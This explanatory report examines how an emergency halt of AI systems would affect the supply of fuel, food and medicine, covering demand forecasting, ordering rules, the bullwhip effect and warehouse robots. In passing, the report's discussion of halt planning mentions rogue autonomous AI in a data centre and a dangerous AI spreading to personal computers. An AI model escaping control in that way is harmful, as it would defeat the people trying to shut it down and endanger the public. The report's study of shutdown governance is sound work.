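# Algorithmic logistics and the supply of fuel, food and medicine during an AI halt

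## What an AI halt would stop and how essential goods reach people

Algorithmic logistics is the use of software to decide how much of each product to order, where to keep it and which vehicle should carry it. Supermarkets, fuel distributors and medicine wholesalers depend on it. Some of this software now uses machine learning, which finds patterns in past data instead of following rules written by a programmer. An AI halt is a deliberate, widespread shutdown of AI systems in an emergency, by order or by agreement. If a government imposed one tonight, would fuel, food and medicine still arrive? If deliveries faltered, how many days would pass before people noticed?

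Nobody has ever carried out a general AI halt, so we can only infer its effects from events that partly resemble one. People who plan for a halt have mostly worried about dangers other than the harm the halt itself might cause. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) describe the technical means governments could use to stop dangerous AI work. Their examples of an emergency are a data centre running a rogue autonomous AI and an attacker using AI for a large cyberattack. Their list of emergency measures includes fail-safes for supply chains, to guard against damage by AI. Their only comment on harm from the shutdown itself is that the power to halt AI could have complex consequences for society.

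### From the dairy to the kitchen

A dairy, for example, decides how many cartons of milk to fill each day from the orders supermarkets have already sent and a guess at those still to come. Someone books a truck to carry the milk to a distribution centre, a warehouse that receives goods from suppliers and sends them on to shops, pharmacies or homes. Staff there check the pallets against the purchase order. The warehouse management system, software that records where each item is and directs people or machines to it, assigns the milk a place in the cold store.

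Later the distribution centre chooses which cartons go to which shop, normally oldest first, and a planner or a program chooses which truck visits which shops and in what order. At the shop, the main decision is how much to order next. Large chains mostly calculate this. The till subtracts each sale from the stock record, a forecast estimates sales until the next delivery, and software orders enough to cover any shortfall. The trade calls this replenishment, which means ordering and delivering goods to replace what customers have bought or used. Online orders require a few more decisions, such as what to substitute when the milk has run out and which van should deliver the order.

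Petrol goes from a refinery to a storage terminal and then by tanker to a filling station. Pills usually pass through a wholesaler before reaching a pharmacy. The equipment and the law differ, but in both cases someone has to decide how much to send, from where, on what vehicle and when.

How long people can manage while those decisions go wrong depends on stock. The usual measure is days of cover, which is stock on hand divided by normal daily demand. A hypothetical shop that holds 240 cartons of milk and sells 120 a day has two days of cover. A distribution centre that holds 3,600 cartons for ten such shops adds three days, if someone can find the milk and send it out. Days of cover equal the time until the shelf is empty only if deliveries stop completely and customers keep buying at the normal rate. Stock lasts longer if some trucks still come, and runs out sooner if people buy extra.

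Just-in-time supply means holding little stock and relying on frequent deliveries timed to need. Firms like it because stock ties up money and space, and some goods spoil. Low stock makes the system fragile when trucks stop, but frequent deliveries make ordering mistakes quicker to correct. A shop that ordered too little on Monday can order more on Tuesday, while an importer that buys three months' stock at a time has to live with its error for a quarter. Just-in-time supply therefore copes fairly well when trucks still run and only the forecasts get worse, which is the main effect the narrower kinds of AI halt would have.

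### Three kinds of software

Shipment release codes depend on record-keeping and would still work if a company deleted every learned model it owns, but public discussion often treats all of this logistics software as AI. Mohammed Alzuhair, a doctoral candidate at Durham University Business School, argues that modern food supply has become dependent on digital approval, because nobody can release, insure or legally sell a shipment that a system cannot confirm. He presents this as a risk of automation and AI together, and he is right that firms now use AI to forecast demand, prioritise shipments and manage stock. But he describes loaded trucks waiting because their release codes do not work, which is a failure of record-keeping.

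Record-keeping and transaction systems store and transmit information such as stock counts, purchase orders, batch numbers, delivery notes and payments. They do not make predictions. They include the till and the core of the warehouse management system, and every step between the dairy and the kitchen uses them. When they fail, staff no longer know what stock they have or where it is, and in a large automated warehouse they may have no practical way to find out.

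Classical optimisation is planning by fixed mathematical rules and solvers that learn nothing from data. The simplest example is an ordering rule. If the target for a shop is *S* cartons, with *I* on hand and *O* already on the way, the shop orders

*Q* = *S* − *I* − *O*

whenever that number is above zero. With a target of 500, 240 on hand and 120 on the way, it orders 140. Truck routing is a harder case of the same kind: the solver searches for the cheapest set of routes that reaches every shop within its delivery window and overloads no truck. None of this needs modern AI. Researchers published a method for dispatching petrol tankers in 1959.

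Firms use machine learning to make estimates. In this chain, its main use is forecasting demand, with separate forecasts at the shop, the distribution centre and the dairy. Firms also use it to predict arrival times, price freight and help warehouse robots recognise objects. The effects of a halt are harder to describe because the different kinds of software use one another's outputs. In the ordering rule above, for example, the target *S* normally comes from a forecast. Without the learned model, the rule still runs, but a person has to set *S* some other way, perhaps from last week's sales.

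General-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, are also machine learning, but they came to logistics later and mostly do different work. Companies sell them to logistics firms as agents, which are models that use other software to carry out tasks with several steps. Agents are a natural fit for jobs that are mostly talk and paperwork, such as booking a truck, chasing a late load or answering a supplier. FreightCaviar's *$13B Freight Credit Crunch*, an issue of a newsletter for freight brokers, reported that the fleet-tracking company Samsara was investing in HappyRobot, which makes agents for freight firms' phone calls and messages. It also reported that UPS was looking into humanoid robots. Such reports are good evidence that the products exist, but they give little reason to think a warehouse would stop without them. It is hard to judge from outside how much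 routine work logistics firms had handed to agents by late 2026.

### Three scopes of halt

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) call the technical, legal and institutional machinery that would let the world halt AI on demand the "Off Switch". They expect it to have several levels but leave open what those should be. For the supply of goods, it makes sense to define the levels by which software stops.

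A model withdrawal, the narrowest halt, shuts down only general-purpose models. A machine-learning halt also shuts down narrow learned models, such as demand forecasters, but leaves ordinary software running. A compute halt shuts down the data centres, along with the ordinary logistics software that runs in them.

| Scope of halt | General-purpose models and agents | Narrow learned models | Classical optimisation | Records and transactions |
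|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model withdrawal | Stop | Run | Run | Run |
| Machine-learning halt | Stop | Stop | Run | Run |
| Compute halt | Stop | Stop | Stops, except on local machines | Stop, except on local machines |

A halt that went according to plan would probably fall near the top of this table. Barnett and colleagues believe many benefits of narrow AI would remain available under the regimes they discuss, and they are not worried about programs that, for example, predict milk sales. The controls on computing they describe range from shutting chips off entirely to permitting workloads that inspectors have verified, and they hope to leave consumer computers alone.

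An emergency halt could shut down more than the plan intends. AI chips may share a site with ordinary servers, a problem that Barnett and Scher list as unsolved. They also ask whether an outside observer can tell the two apart at the level of a data centre, since satellite images may not show enough detail. If an authority had to act quickly and couldn't separate the dangerous machines from the rest, it might cut power to the whole building, which could make a supermarket's stock records unavailable.

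A halt could also stop too little. If officials enforced it only through specialised AI chips, many demand forecasters would keep working because they are small enough to run on ordinary processors. Stopping them would take a legal rule and some trust that thousands of firms were obeying it. The machine-learning halt is therefore the hardest of the three to enforce and perhaps the least likely to be imposed deliberately. Analysing it still helps to show what learned forecasts contribute when everything else is running.

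The table does not include last-resort measures. Barnett and colleagues suggest research into shutting down parts of the electrical grid or disabling electronics with electromagnetic pulses in case a dangerous AI spreads to personal computers, though they doubt whether even that would be feasible. Under such measures, fuel pumps and cold stores would fail for lack of electricity, causing the same shortages as any other blackout.

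### The model withdrawal of June 2026

One model withdrawal has taken place, and it was small. On the evening of 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department directed the AI developer Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Graylin and Rosenwasser write in the legal publication Lawfare that the United States had previously applied export controls to AI chips but never to a model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone.

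According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received the directive at 5:21pm Eastern time. It announced the same day that it was disabling Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all its customers. About two weeks later, the Commerce Department let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. This is a modest precedent for exemptions in a halt order. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) dates the return of access to 1 July.

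The complaints came from the technology industry. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes security teams that had been using Mythos to look for software flaws, and a letter from more than a hundred executives asking the administration to lift its ban. The article names no logistics firm. A short search of other coverage also found no reports of late deliveries or idle warehouses.

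That silence is weak evidence. *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Stan, 2026) reported that the two models had been on the market for three days, and hardly any company rebuilds its dispatch office around a new model that quickly. Customers could also switch to Anthropic's other models, which stayed available throughout. A withdrawal of all general-purpose models would leave no such substitute. Some firms may also depend on models without knowing it. Forrester's *Total Recall* advises companies to find out which models are in the tools they buy and whether the vendors have tested a fallback.

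The episode is more useful as evidence of how an order can spread beyond its target. The government aimed at foreign nationals but also cut Americans off from the models, because the operator could not separate the two groups. An order against AI chips in a shared data centre could spread in the same way. Logistics firms also cannot read the rules in advance and plan around them. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted in October that the administration had still not published its framework for AI models, which left it unclear even which models the framework covers.

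### IT outages as evidence

The best evidence on the wider halts comes from IT outages, including those that follow cyberattacks. Outages provide more evidence than any simulation because staff actually have to move goods without the software, and there are dates and quantities to examine afterwards. But an outage differs from a halt in several ways, some of which make the estimate too high and others too low.

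The first problem is that an outage usually takes away the records along with the AI. In 2021 a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock a company's computers and demand payment, hit the meat producer JBS Foods. Alzuhair recounts that plants stopped although the animals, workers and buildings were all there. A model withdrawal would leave the plants' records and ordinary control software alone, so the JBS stoppage greatly overstates the harm a withdrawal would do. Alzuhair's warning that manual intervention becomes necessary after about 72 hours overstates it too. He gives no source for the figure, and he is describing digital records drifting away from what is actually on the shelves, which does not begin where the records keep running. The victim of a cyberattack must also clean its machines and check its data before it can trust them again, whereas after a halt the data should be intact.

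An outage, however, typically hits one company. Its customers go to another supermarket, and its suppliers sell to someone else. Shelves across a town can look nearly normal while one chain is struggling, because its rivals' spare capacity absorbs some of the disruption. In a general halt, the rivals have the same problem on the same day. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, make the general point that failures may become correlated when essential institutions share models or infrastructure. A mild example in logistics was a cloud outage on 12 June 2025, which disrupted several freight platforms at once, according to FreightCaviar. They included Truckstop, where truckers find loads, and Project44, which tracks shipments. Of the events mentioned so far, this outage is the closest to a compute halt, though other cloud providers kept running.

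Outages are good evidence about the first week of a halt but very weak evidence about the third month, because they last only hours or weeks and everyone involved is working to end them. Barnett and Scher imagine a short-term pause of months to years, followed by a moratorium that could last even longer. A warehouse can get through a bad weekend with overtime and an old forecast, but not through a winter in which demand has changed. However, a firm with months to adapt can hire planners and rebuild its ordering on simpler methods, which no firm can do during a three-day outage.

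Unlike an outage, which comes without warning, a halt by agreement might come with days of notice, enough to print stock lists, save the latest forecasts and fill the shops, although the order of June 2026 took effect immediately. But a public announcement would also lead some shoppers and drivers to stock up before any delivery had failed. A computer fault inside one company seldom has that effect, because customers learn of it only when they find goods missing.

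The damage a firm suffers in a full outage is a reasonable upper limit on what it would suffer in a model withdrawal of the same length. For a compute halt, the shortages the public sees in a single-firm outage are closer to a lower limit. A machine-learning halt falls between the two, and there is no reason to expect the overestimate and the underestimate to cancel out. Each outage therefore needs to be corrected separately, by subtracting the harm that came from missing records and then considering what customers would have found if every other shop in town had lacked the same software.

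## Demand forecasting and automatic ordering

A machine-learning halt would take away the learned forecasts that many retailers feed into their automatic orders. The harm would depend on how much accuracy shops lose by switching to simpler forecasts. Researchers have measured this loss on real sales data, and for most products it is smaller than the headline figures suggest.

### How a retailer makes a forecast

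Forecasts start with a record of how many units of each product each shop sold each day. The retailer adds what it knows about the coming days: its prices, planned promotions, holidays, and perhaps a weather forecast. Sales can understate demand, since a shop that ran out of bread at noon sold less than its customers wanted. *DeepStock* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba corrects for this by extrapolating the missed sales from the time of day when stock ran out.

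The usual learned model for forecasting demand is a large set of decision trees. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the inputs (is the price below normal, is tomorrow a Saturday) that ends in a number. The software builds hundreds of small trees one after another, fitting each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones. LightGBM is a popular free program for this, and *Hierarchical Forecasting at Scale* (2023) describes an e-commerce firm that uses it for its main product forecast. One model can cover thousands of products at once, so data on how one brand of ice cream sells in a heatwave also improves the forecast for another brand with a shorter sales record.

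A single-number forecast is not enough for ordering because it does not show how wrong it might be, so forecasters produce a range, usually as quantiles. If the 80% quantile for tomorrow is 120 cartons, sales should stay at or below 120 on four days out of five. Iyer and Dabbeeru (2026), in *Forecasting Retail Sales at Every Grain*, built such ranges from each model's past errors on public data from four retailers. For single products in single shops, the 80% ranges contained 79% of actual sales. Which quantile to order depends on costs. If a missed sale costs four times as much as an unsold unit, the cheapest order for one day is the 80% quantile, since 4 ÷ (4 + 1) = 0.8.

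### From the forecast to the order

The forecast enters the ordering rule described earlier through the target stock, *S*:

*S* = *d* × *T* + *z* × *σ* × √*T*

Here *d* is expected daily demand and *T* is the number of days the order has to cover. The typical daily forecast error is *σ*, measured as a standard deviation, and *z* is a number the retailer picks according to how often it can tolerate running out. The first term is the demand the retailer expects. The second is safety stock, the extra it holds in case the forecast is wrong. (Fuller versions add something for late deliveries.)

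Suppose a shop sells 100 units a day, orders to cover four days and has a daily forecast error of 20 units. It accepts a 5% chance of running out in each interval, which corresponds to *z* = 1.645 if errors follow the normal bell curve. Safety stock is then 1.645 × 20 × √4, or about 66 units, and the target is 466 units.

Suppose losing the learned model raises the daily error to 30 units and nobody changes the safety stock. The typical error over four days rises from 40 units to 60. The 66 units of safety stock then cover only 1.1 standard deviations, and the chance of running out rises to about 14%.

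That would be less noticeable in the shop than it sounds, because the shop tends to run out late in the interval and by only a few units. Average unmet demand rises from 0.8 units per interval to 4.1, which is about 1% of what customers wanted to buy.

The square root in the formula assumes that a forecast that is too low today is as likely to be too high as too low tomorrow, so that errors partly cancel. Running out is much more likely when the forecast is wrong in the same direction every day. If a daily error of 20 persists through all four days, it adds up to 80, and the original 66 units leave a 21% chance of running out. A replacement forecast that misses a promotion or a change of season is therefore more likely to empty a shelf than one that is only slightly noisier.

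### What the M5 competition measured

The 50% rise in error above was an assumption. The best-known source for a measured figure is the M5 competition, which ran from March to June 2020 on Walmart data. *The M5 Accuracy competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) describes the design. Teams received more than five years of daily sales for 3,049 products in ten American shops, with prices, holidays and other events. They had to forecast the next 28 days for every product in every shop, 30,490 series in all. The organisers also added these forecasts up into totals for products, departments, shops and states, and scored each team at twelve levels of detail. The score, where lower is better, divides a method's error by the typical day-to-day change in past sales and gives more weight to products that bring in more money.

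YeonJun Im, an undergraduate in South Korea, won against more than 5,500 other teams. Im trained 220 LightGBM models on different slices of the data and forecast each product's sales with the plain average of six of them. The winning score was 0.520, which was 22.4% better than the 0.671 for exponential smoothing, the strongest of the standard methods that the organisers ran for comparison. Exponential smoothing dates from the 1950s. Its simplest form takes a weighted average of the latest sales and the previous forecast, and fuller versions add a trend and a weekly pattern. *Wielding Occam's razor* (2021) notes that exponential smoothing outperformed 92.5% of the teams.

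The 22.4% is an average over all twelve levels, but automatic ordering uses only the most detailed one, a single product in a single shop. At that level the winner had an error of 0.884 and exponential smoothing had 0.915. Replacing the learned model with exponential smoothing would therefore raise the error by 3.5%.

The table puts the M5 scores into the worked example, on the assumption that the daily error of 20 belongs to the winning method.

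| Forecasting method | M5 score, one product in one shop | Daily error in the example | Chance of running out | Extra units to get back to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winning LightGBM average | 0.884 | 20.0 | 5.0% | 0 |
| Exponential smoothing | 0.915 | 20.7 | 5.6% | 2 |
| Moving average | 0.938 | 21.2 | 6.1% | 4 |
| Same weekday last week | 1.176 | 26.6 | 10.8% | 22 |
| Yesterday's sales | 1.253 | 28.3 | 12.3% | 27 |

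Even the crudest method in the table has a smaller error than the assumed 30. The last column shows that with exponential smoothing the shop needs only two more units of a product that sells a hundred a day. Theodorou and Spiliotis (2023), in *Better Forecasts or More Appropriate Stock Control Policies?*, similarly concluded from simulations on the M5 data that a better stock rule can save more than a better forecast.

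The margin is so thin at this level because the daily sales of one product in one shop are mostly chance. No model can predict whether three people or five will buy mustard on Tuesday. In larger totals the random variation cancels out, so a model can gain accuracy by making good use of the calendar. For the total of all ten shops, the winner's error was less than half that of exponential smoothing. Retailers use totals like these to roster staff and book trucks, so a machine-learning halt might cause overtime and badly filled trucks before it affected what was on the shelves.

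M5 had a second track, described in *The M5 uncertainty competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues, 2021), in which teams forecast the whole range of possible sales. This is closer to what planners need to set safety stock. *A white-boxed ISSM approach to estimate uncertainty distributions of Walmart sales* (2021) reports that a refined classical method, built on exponential smoothing, came sixth overall. It came first, ahead of all the machine learning methods, at forecasting sales of single products in single shops, which is the task most relevant to ordering.

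The 3.5% is uncertain, partly because the data end in 2016. *Exploring the representativeness of the M5 competition data* (2021) found only small differences between them and the sales of grocery chains in Ecuador and Greece, but that comparison still covers only three chains. A later test on part of the same data found a bigger gap. Marik, Saha and Chatterjee (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, forecast one day ahead for a group of food products in Walmart's Californian shops. The error of exponential smoothing was 21% higher than that of their most accurate neural network. Using that figure raises the chance of running out in the worked example from 5% to about 9%. A shop that reorders every few days needs forecasts for a period between their one day and M5's 28, so 6% to 9% is a reasonable range for an ordinary product.

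The bell curve is also a rough fit. In 73% of the M5 series that track one product in one shop, sales were intermittent, with many days of none. The formula handles such products badly, but they also depend on it least. For example, a shop that sells one jar a week and keeps three on the shelf has three weeks of stock whatever the forecast is.

### Forecasting models since M5

LightGBM was still competitive with newer models in October 2026. Iyer and Dabbeeru compared it with several of them, including a neural network that carries a summary of each product's situation forward under the planned prices and promotions. Neither LightGBM nor the neural network was consistently better. The plain average of their forecasts had the lowest error in 22 of 27 comparisons, so averaging several decent models, the approach that won in 2020, still works well.

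The main new method since M5 is the pretrained time-series model, a neural network that has already trained on a huge collection of series and can forecast a new one without further training. Google's TimesFM is an example. It was less accurate than LightGBM on all nine data sets that Iyer and Dabbeeru used when it didn't have the promotion plan, and more accurate on one when it did. Timestral, from the French developer Mistral, did badly on the weekly data when it had the plan, because a few extreme values in its output pushed its forecasts far above actual sales.

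Published scores for pretrained forecasting models warrant some caution. *Foundation or Formula?* (2026) cites an audit by Meyer and colleagues of 401 data sets that researchers had used to evaluate 22 such models. Only about 6% of the data sets had never appeared in any model's training material, which means many of the tests measured the models' memory of the data as well as their forecasting skill.

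Pretrained forecasting models make a halt order harder to draft. The same model can serve any retailer, so in that sense it is general-purpose, although it can only continue a series of numbers. TimesFM, one such model, has 200 million parameters, which is tiny by the standards of chatbots. An order that defined its targets by size or computing power would not cover it, but a ban on all pretrained models would, possibly unintentionally.

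### Software that learns how much to order

Some retailers have gone further and let a model learn what to order. They use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many decisions in a simulator and gradually favours those that turn out well. In *Deep Inventory Management*, Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues (2022) at Amazon turned the company's historical records into a simulator with uncertain delivery times and lost sales, and trained an ordering policy in it. The policy outperformed a classical ordering formula in both simulation and real use. A later Amazon paper, *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management* (Maggiar, Eisenach and colleagues, 2025), applied reinforcement learning to perishable goods, among other problems.

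For several years it was unclear whether learned ordering policies were worth the effort. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) summarises earlier benchmarks in which these policies could match good rules of thumb on some standard problems, but only after extensive tuning, and specialised methods often did better.

Alibaba has since published the most detailed account of full-scale use. By October 2025, a single learned policy set the orders for all the stock that Alibaba itself owns and sells on Tmall, covering more than a million combinations of product and warehouse. Xie and colleagues made this work by keeping the classical ordering rule and using a neural network only to set the target. The network calculates the target by weighting recent demand, longer-term demand and two forecasts, then adding a constant.

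Their pilot in July 2024 covered a tenth of the imported products, chosen because their stock was badly managed. Compared with the rest, the pilot products ran out slightly less often and spent 9.5 fewer days in stock. The wider rollout in April 2025 is a fairer guide. Stock fell by the equivalent of one day's sales for imported products and two days' sales for domestic products, with no distinguishable change in how often products ran out. These results were measured against a simulation of the old system under that month's conditions, because too few products still used the old system for a direct comparison.

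The learned policy let Alibaba hold less stock. The company puts the reduction at 350 million yuan out of an average 5 billion, or 7%. A retailer that lost such a policy overnight in a halt would be left with the lower stock that the policy had made safe. It would run out of goods more often until it had added back a day or two's worth of stock. It might need more than that, because the old system used for comparison was itself partly learned.

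It is hard to say how many other retailers order this way. Alibaba's earlier learned policies needed a dedicated team of scientists, while the older approach of forecasting demand and then calculating the order needed engineers and one or two scientists. That difference in staffing is a good reason for a small chain not to adopt learned policies.

### What a shop could use instead

The best substitute on the first day is the last forecast the model produced before it was shut off. Ordering software can keep using saved numbers if someone has exported them to a place the halt does not affect. The forecast would lose almost no accuracy in the first few days, and only slowly after that. Iyer and Dabbeeru had LightGBM forecast a whole year in blocks of 13 weeks, using its own earlier forecasts in place of new sales data. Between the first block and the last, the error for single products in single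 shops rose by 7% to 24% on four of the seven data sets and fell on the other three. These results are encouraging, but the model was given the year's prices and promotions. A saved forecast goes wrong as soon as the retailer changes its plans, and it may cover only a few weeks.

A moving average, the mean of sales over the last week or two, is slightly less accurate than the saved forecast at first. Each day's sales update it, though, so in a halt of several months it would probably become the more accurate of the two. It ignores weekdays, holidays and promotions. It also falls after a shortage, because an empty shelf has no sales, and the next order is then too small unless someone leaves those days out. Exponential smoothing with a weekly pattern is better still, and an ordinary spreadsheet can run it. Because it fits a few numbers to past data, it might count as machine learning under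 a very literal halt order, but inspectors could not find every spreadsheet that used it.

Repeating last week is much cruder, and the result depends on whether the shop repeats its sales or its orders. The M5 score of 1.176 is for using last week's sales as the forecast while the ordering rule still subtracts the stock on hand. If a shop instead repeats last week's orders without checking its stock, its errors accumulate. For example, if it orders 100 units a day and demand rises to 105, the 66 units of safety stock run out in 13 days. Repeating orders is acceptable for a long weekend, but after that staff need to correct the orders against a stock count.

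Judgement comes last, mainly because there are too many decisions. The five supermarkets that van Donselaar and colleagues studied had 19,417 combinations of product and shop, or nearly 3,900 products per shop on average. A manager who gave each product ten seconds would need almost eleven hours to go through them once. It makes sense for managers to judge only the few dozen products where the simple methods are obviously wrong.

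### Which goods would suffer first

Promoted goods are the most exposed. Iyer and Dabbeeru switched off LightGBM's price and promotion inputs and compared its forecasts for periods with a planned promotion or price cut. For soft drinks at Dominick's, a Chicago chain that ran frequent deals, the forecast fell by 73%. At Walmart, where the recorded promotions and price cuts mattered far less, it fell by 4%. If a promotion lifts sales of a drink to 100 units a day, a forecast that misses the promotion might expect 27. The target for four days would then be 174 units instead of 466, and the shelf would be empty before the end of the second day.

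But the missing information is a promotion calendar, which a person can read. A planner who remembers that the last similar promotion tripled sales can adjust the forecast by hand and recover most of the lost accuracy. Retailers can also cancel the promotion, and most probably would in an emergency.

Fresh food is harder, because a shop cannot rely on extra stock that will rot. The simulation by Marik and colleagues comes close to this situation. Each day's order equalled the forecast, with no safety stock, and unsold goods were not carried over to the next day. The best model, a learned one, met 63% of demand, while exponential smoothing met 58% and repeating yesterday's sales met 53%. All three figures are low because the test left out the margin for error that any real shop would include. The gap of five percentage points between the learned model and exponential smoothing is still a rough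 indication of how much fresh food might be missing from the shelves, or be wasted if the shop orders more to compensate.

A 14-day average is a poor forecast for seasonal goods when the season changes. It reflects demand from about a week earlier, and the order has to cover the days ahead, so the forecast is roughly nine days behind. If demand is rising by 3 units a day, the forecast falls short by 27 units a day, or 108 over four days, which is more than the safety stock in the worked example. A halt in the second week of December would therefore do much more harm than one in February. For these products, last year's sales for the same weeks are a better guide than last week's sales, and most retailers still have those records.

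Products added to the range during a halt have no saved forecast and no sales history to average. The effect would be small at first but would grow over the months as the range changed.

### What happens when managers overrule the software

Managers already change automatic orders. *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment* (van Donselaar et al., 2010) compared the software's suggestions with actual orders at a supermarket chain. Managers consistently moved orders from busy days to quieter ones. This improved on the system in one respect, because the managers took into account the work of unpacking and shelving, which the software did not account for.

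Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) found the opposite on average. In their field experiment at a car parts retailer, merchants could override a data-driven tool that managed the stock, and their overrides reduced profitability by nearly 6%. The overrides did help with products still in their growth stage, where the tool had less history to draw on.

These results are reasonably consistent. People improve a forecast when they know a fact that the software lacks, such as who is on shift tomorrow or how a new product is catching on. When they adjust a forecast for a mature product with years of sales data, they mostly add noise. The managers in both studies were editing a number that was already roughly right, so neither study shows how well they would do without one, as they would have to in a badly prepared halt. This is another reason to save the last forecast, which would give people a number to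 edit.

### When the forecasts failed in spring 2020

The M5 competition began in March 2020, as the pandemic was making retailers' forecasts unreliable. Its data ended in 2016, so the teams did not have to forecast pandemic demand. That May, Will Douglas Heaven reported in MIT Technology Review on a company supplying sauces and condiments to shops in India. Bulk orders had disrupted its automated stock system, and the sales forecasts it used for reordering no longer matched what people were buying, so it had to call in outside help.

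A decision tree cannot do much better in such a week, because it builds its forecasts from averages of past cases and cannot predict sales several times higher than any in its training data. Once the surge enters the record of recent sales, the model can make the opposite mistake and forecast high demand from households whose cupboards are full. Newer models may have the same weakness. When Iyer and Dabbeeru added a one-period promotion to the plan, their neural network also raised its forecast for the following period on six of the eight data sets where they could check, although shoppers who had stocked up would buy less.

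Spring 2020 is a useful comparison because the announcement of an AI halt might also set off panic buying, although nobody switched off any software then. During the panic buying, machine-learning forecasts would be poor even if they stayed on, so a shop would lose little by not having them. The accuracy that M5 measured is worth most in ordinary weeks, so losing the forecasts would do most of its damage after the first rush had passed.

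### Would a return to manual ordering make orders swing more?

A small change in what shoppers buy can become a large change in what factories have to make. This is called the bullwhip effect. Orders vary more than sales, and the variation grows at each step up the supply chain. The standard measure is the variance of a shop's orders divided by the variance of its sales, where a ratio above 1 means amplification.

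Chen, Drezner, Ryan and Simchi-Levi published the usual formula in 2000, and the simplest case is easy to derive. A shop forecasts with a moving average of the last *p* days and orders every day, with a target that covers *L* days of demand plus a fixed safety stock. Its order is yesterday's sales plus any change in the target. When a new day enters the average and an old one drops out, the target changes by *L*/*p* times the difference between them. Yesterday's sales therefore count 1 + *L*/*p* times in the order, and the sales of the day that dropped out count −*L*/*p* times. If daily sales are independent of one another, the ratio is

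Var(orders) ÷ Var(sales) = (1 + *L*/*p*)² + (*L*/*p*)² = 1 + 2*L*/*p* + 2*L*²/*p*²

With four days to cover and a 28-day average, the ratio is 1.3. It rises to 2.8 with a 7-day average and to 7.2 with a 3-day average. When the distribution centre does the same with the orders it receives from shops, the ratios at least multiply, so two steps with 7-day averages give at least 7.8.

People who take over from software tend to react to what they have just seen, as a short average does. They also forget what is already on its way. In the earlier example of the ordering rule, the right order was 140 cartons because 120 were already in transit. A manager who forgets those 120 cartons orders 260, and does it again the next day if the truck is late. John Sterman documented this mistake in 1989 with the Beer Distribution Game, a simulated supply chain in which players manage the stock by hand. Real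 shortages also inflate orders, because buyers who expect their supplier to ration deliveries ask for more than they need, as Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang pointed out in 1997.

So a sudden and unguided return to manual ordering would probably make the swings worse for some weeks. The shop can avoid this by freezing its targets at the last saved values, so that each order simply replaces what customers bought and the ratio is exactly 1. Frozen targets slowly become wrong, as saved forecasts do, but a planner can revise them once a week and spread the change over several orders.

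Frozen targets do not prevent every retailer from deciding in the same week to hold a little more stock. Gieger and Metzger (2026), in *How using autonomous AI in supply chains can build economic resilience*, warn that firms whose AI systems use similar data and logic could all turn to the same suppliers at once. Metzger works for SAP, a software company that sells such systems, so the warning is not promotional. The same thing could happen when the systems are switched off, if every firm uses the same fallback. In the worked example, a shop that switched to using last week's sales as its forecast would want 22 extra units of the product. If every shop ordered them on the same day, the supplier's orders would jump by 22% with no change in what people were eating. Spread over two weeks, the increase would be under 2% a day, which most suppliers would hardly notice.

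## Warehouse software and robots

After a shop places an order, a distribution centre has to find the goods and load them onto a truck. People could do this from paper lists in some centres, but in others the layout keeps them from reaching the goods safely. During a halt, this difference would matter more than how much AI the centre uses.

### Where people walk to the shelves

Suppose a pharmacy orders painkillers, plasters and baby formula from a warehouse where staff walk to the shelves. The warehouse management system checks that all three are in stock, reserves them and sends a picker's handheld scanner a list sorted so that the picker does not double back. The picker scans each shelf and item, and the system subtracts the item from the stock record. At the packing bench, the system prints a label showing which truck should take the box.

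Warehouse software sorts the picking list using classical optimisation, and without this sorting pickers walk further. A warehouse might also use a learned model to help choose which products to keep near the packing benches, or to estimate how many people the evening shift needs. If the model stops, the products stay where they are and a supervisor decides the staffing.

Losing the warehouse management system does much more harm, especially if products have no fixed places. Where plasters always sit in the same bay, experienced staff can find them from memory. Many online retailers instead put each delivery wherever there is a gap. This saves space, but staff then have only the stock record to tell them where things are. If three of a warehouse's 40,000 bins hold a particular painkiller, someone opening bins at random would need to open (40,000 + 1) ÷ (3 + 1), or about 10,000, on average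 to find it. At five seconds a bin, that is nearly 14 hours for one item.

A stock list printed the night before solves most of this on the first day. The list goes out of date as staff empty and fill bins, unless they record every movement. For food and medicine, they also need to record expiry dates and batch numbers, or the company cannot trace a faulty batch later.

### Where robots bring the shelves to people

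In many of Amazon's warehouses, goods sit in tall shelving units called pods. A flat robot drives under a pod, lifts it and carries it to a workstation, where a person takes out the ordered item. The warehouse management system records which pods hold that item. A central coordinator assigns the job to a robot, and traffic control software plans a path that avoids other robots.

Traffic control does not require machine learning. One classical method, prioritised planning, sets the robots' paths one at a time and treats each finished path as an obstacle for the next robot. *DEEPFLEET* (2025), a paper from Amazon Robotics, lists it among the rule-based methods that were the most successful until recently, but says these methods struggle when they must account for how real robots accelerate and turn. Learned methods can do better. In MIT's *New AI model could streamline operations in a robotic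 warehouse*, Andrea Lodi of Cornell Tech, who did not work on the model, says it improved on the best search methods in speed and solution quality. The article also says that simpler rules could be easier to run and maintain in a real warehouse.

If the traffic controller stops, the robots stop too. If only the warehouse management system stops, the robots can still drive but get no instructions about what to fetch. Once the robots were safely off, workers could walk down their lanes with a printed list of where goods are stored. Without that list, they would have to search thousands of pods, because Amazon stores goods wherever there is room.

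### What DeepFleet adds

In mid-2025 Amazon announced DeepFleet, a "generative AI foundation model" that it said would coordinate its warehouse robots and cut their travel time by 10%. Amazon's technical publications show that the robots can move without it.

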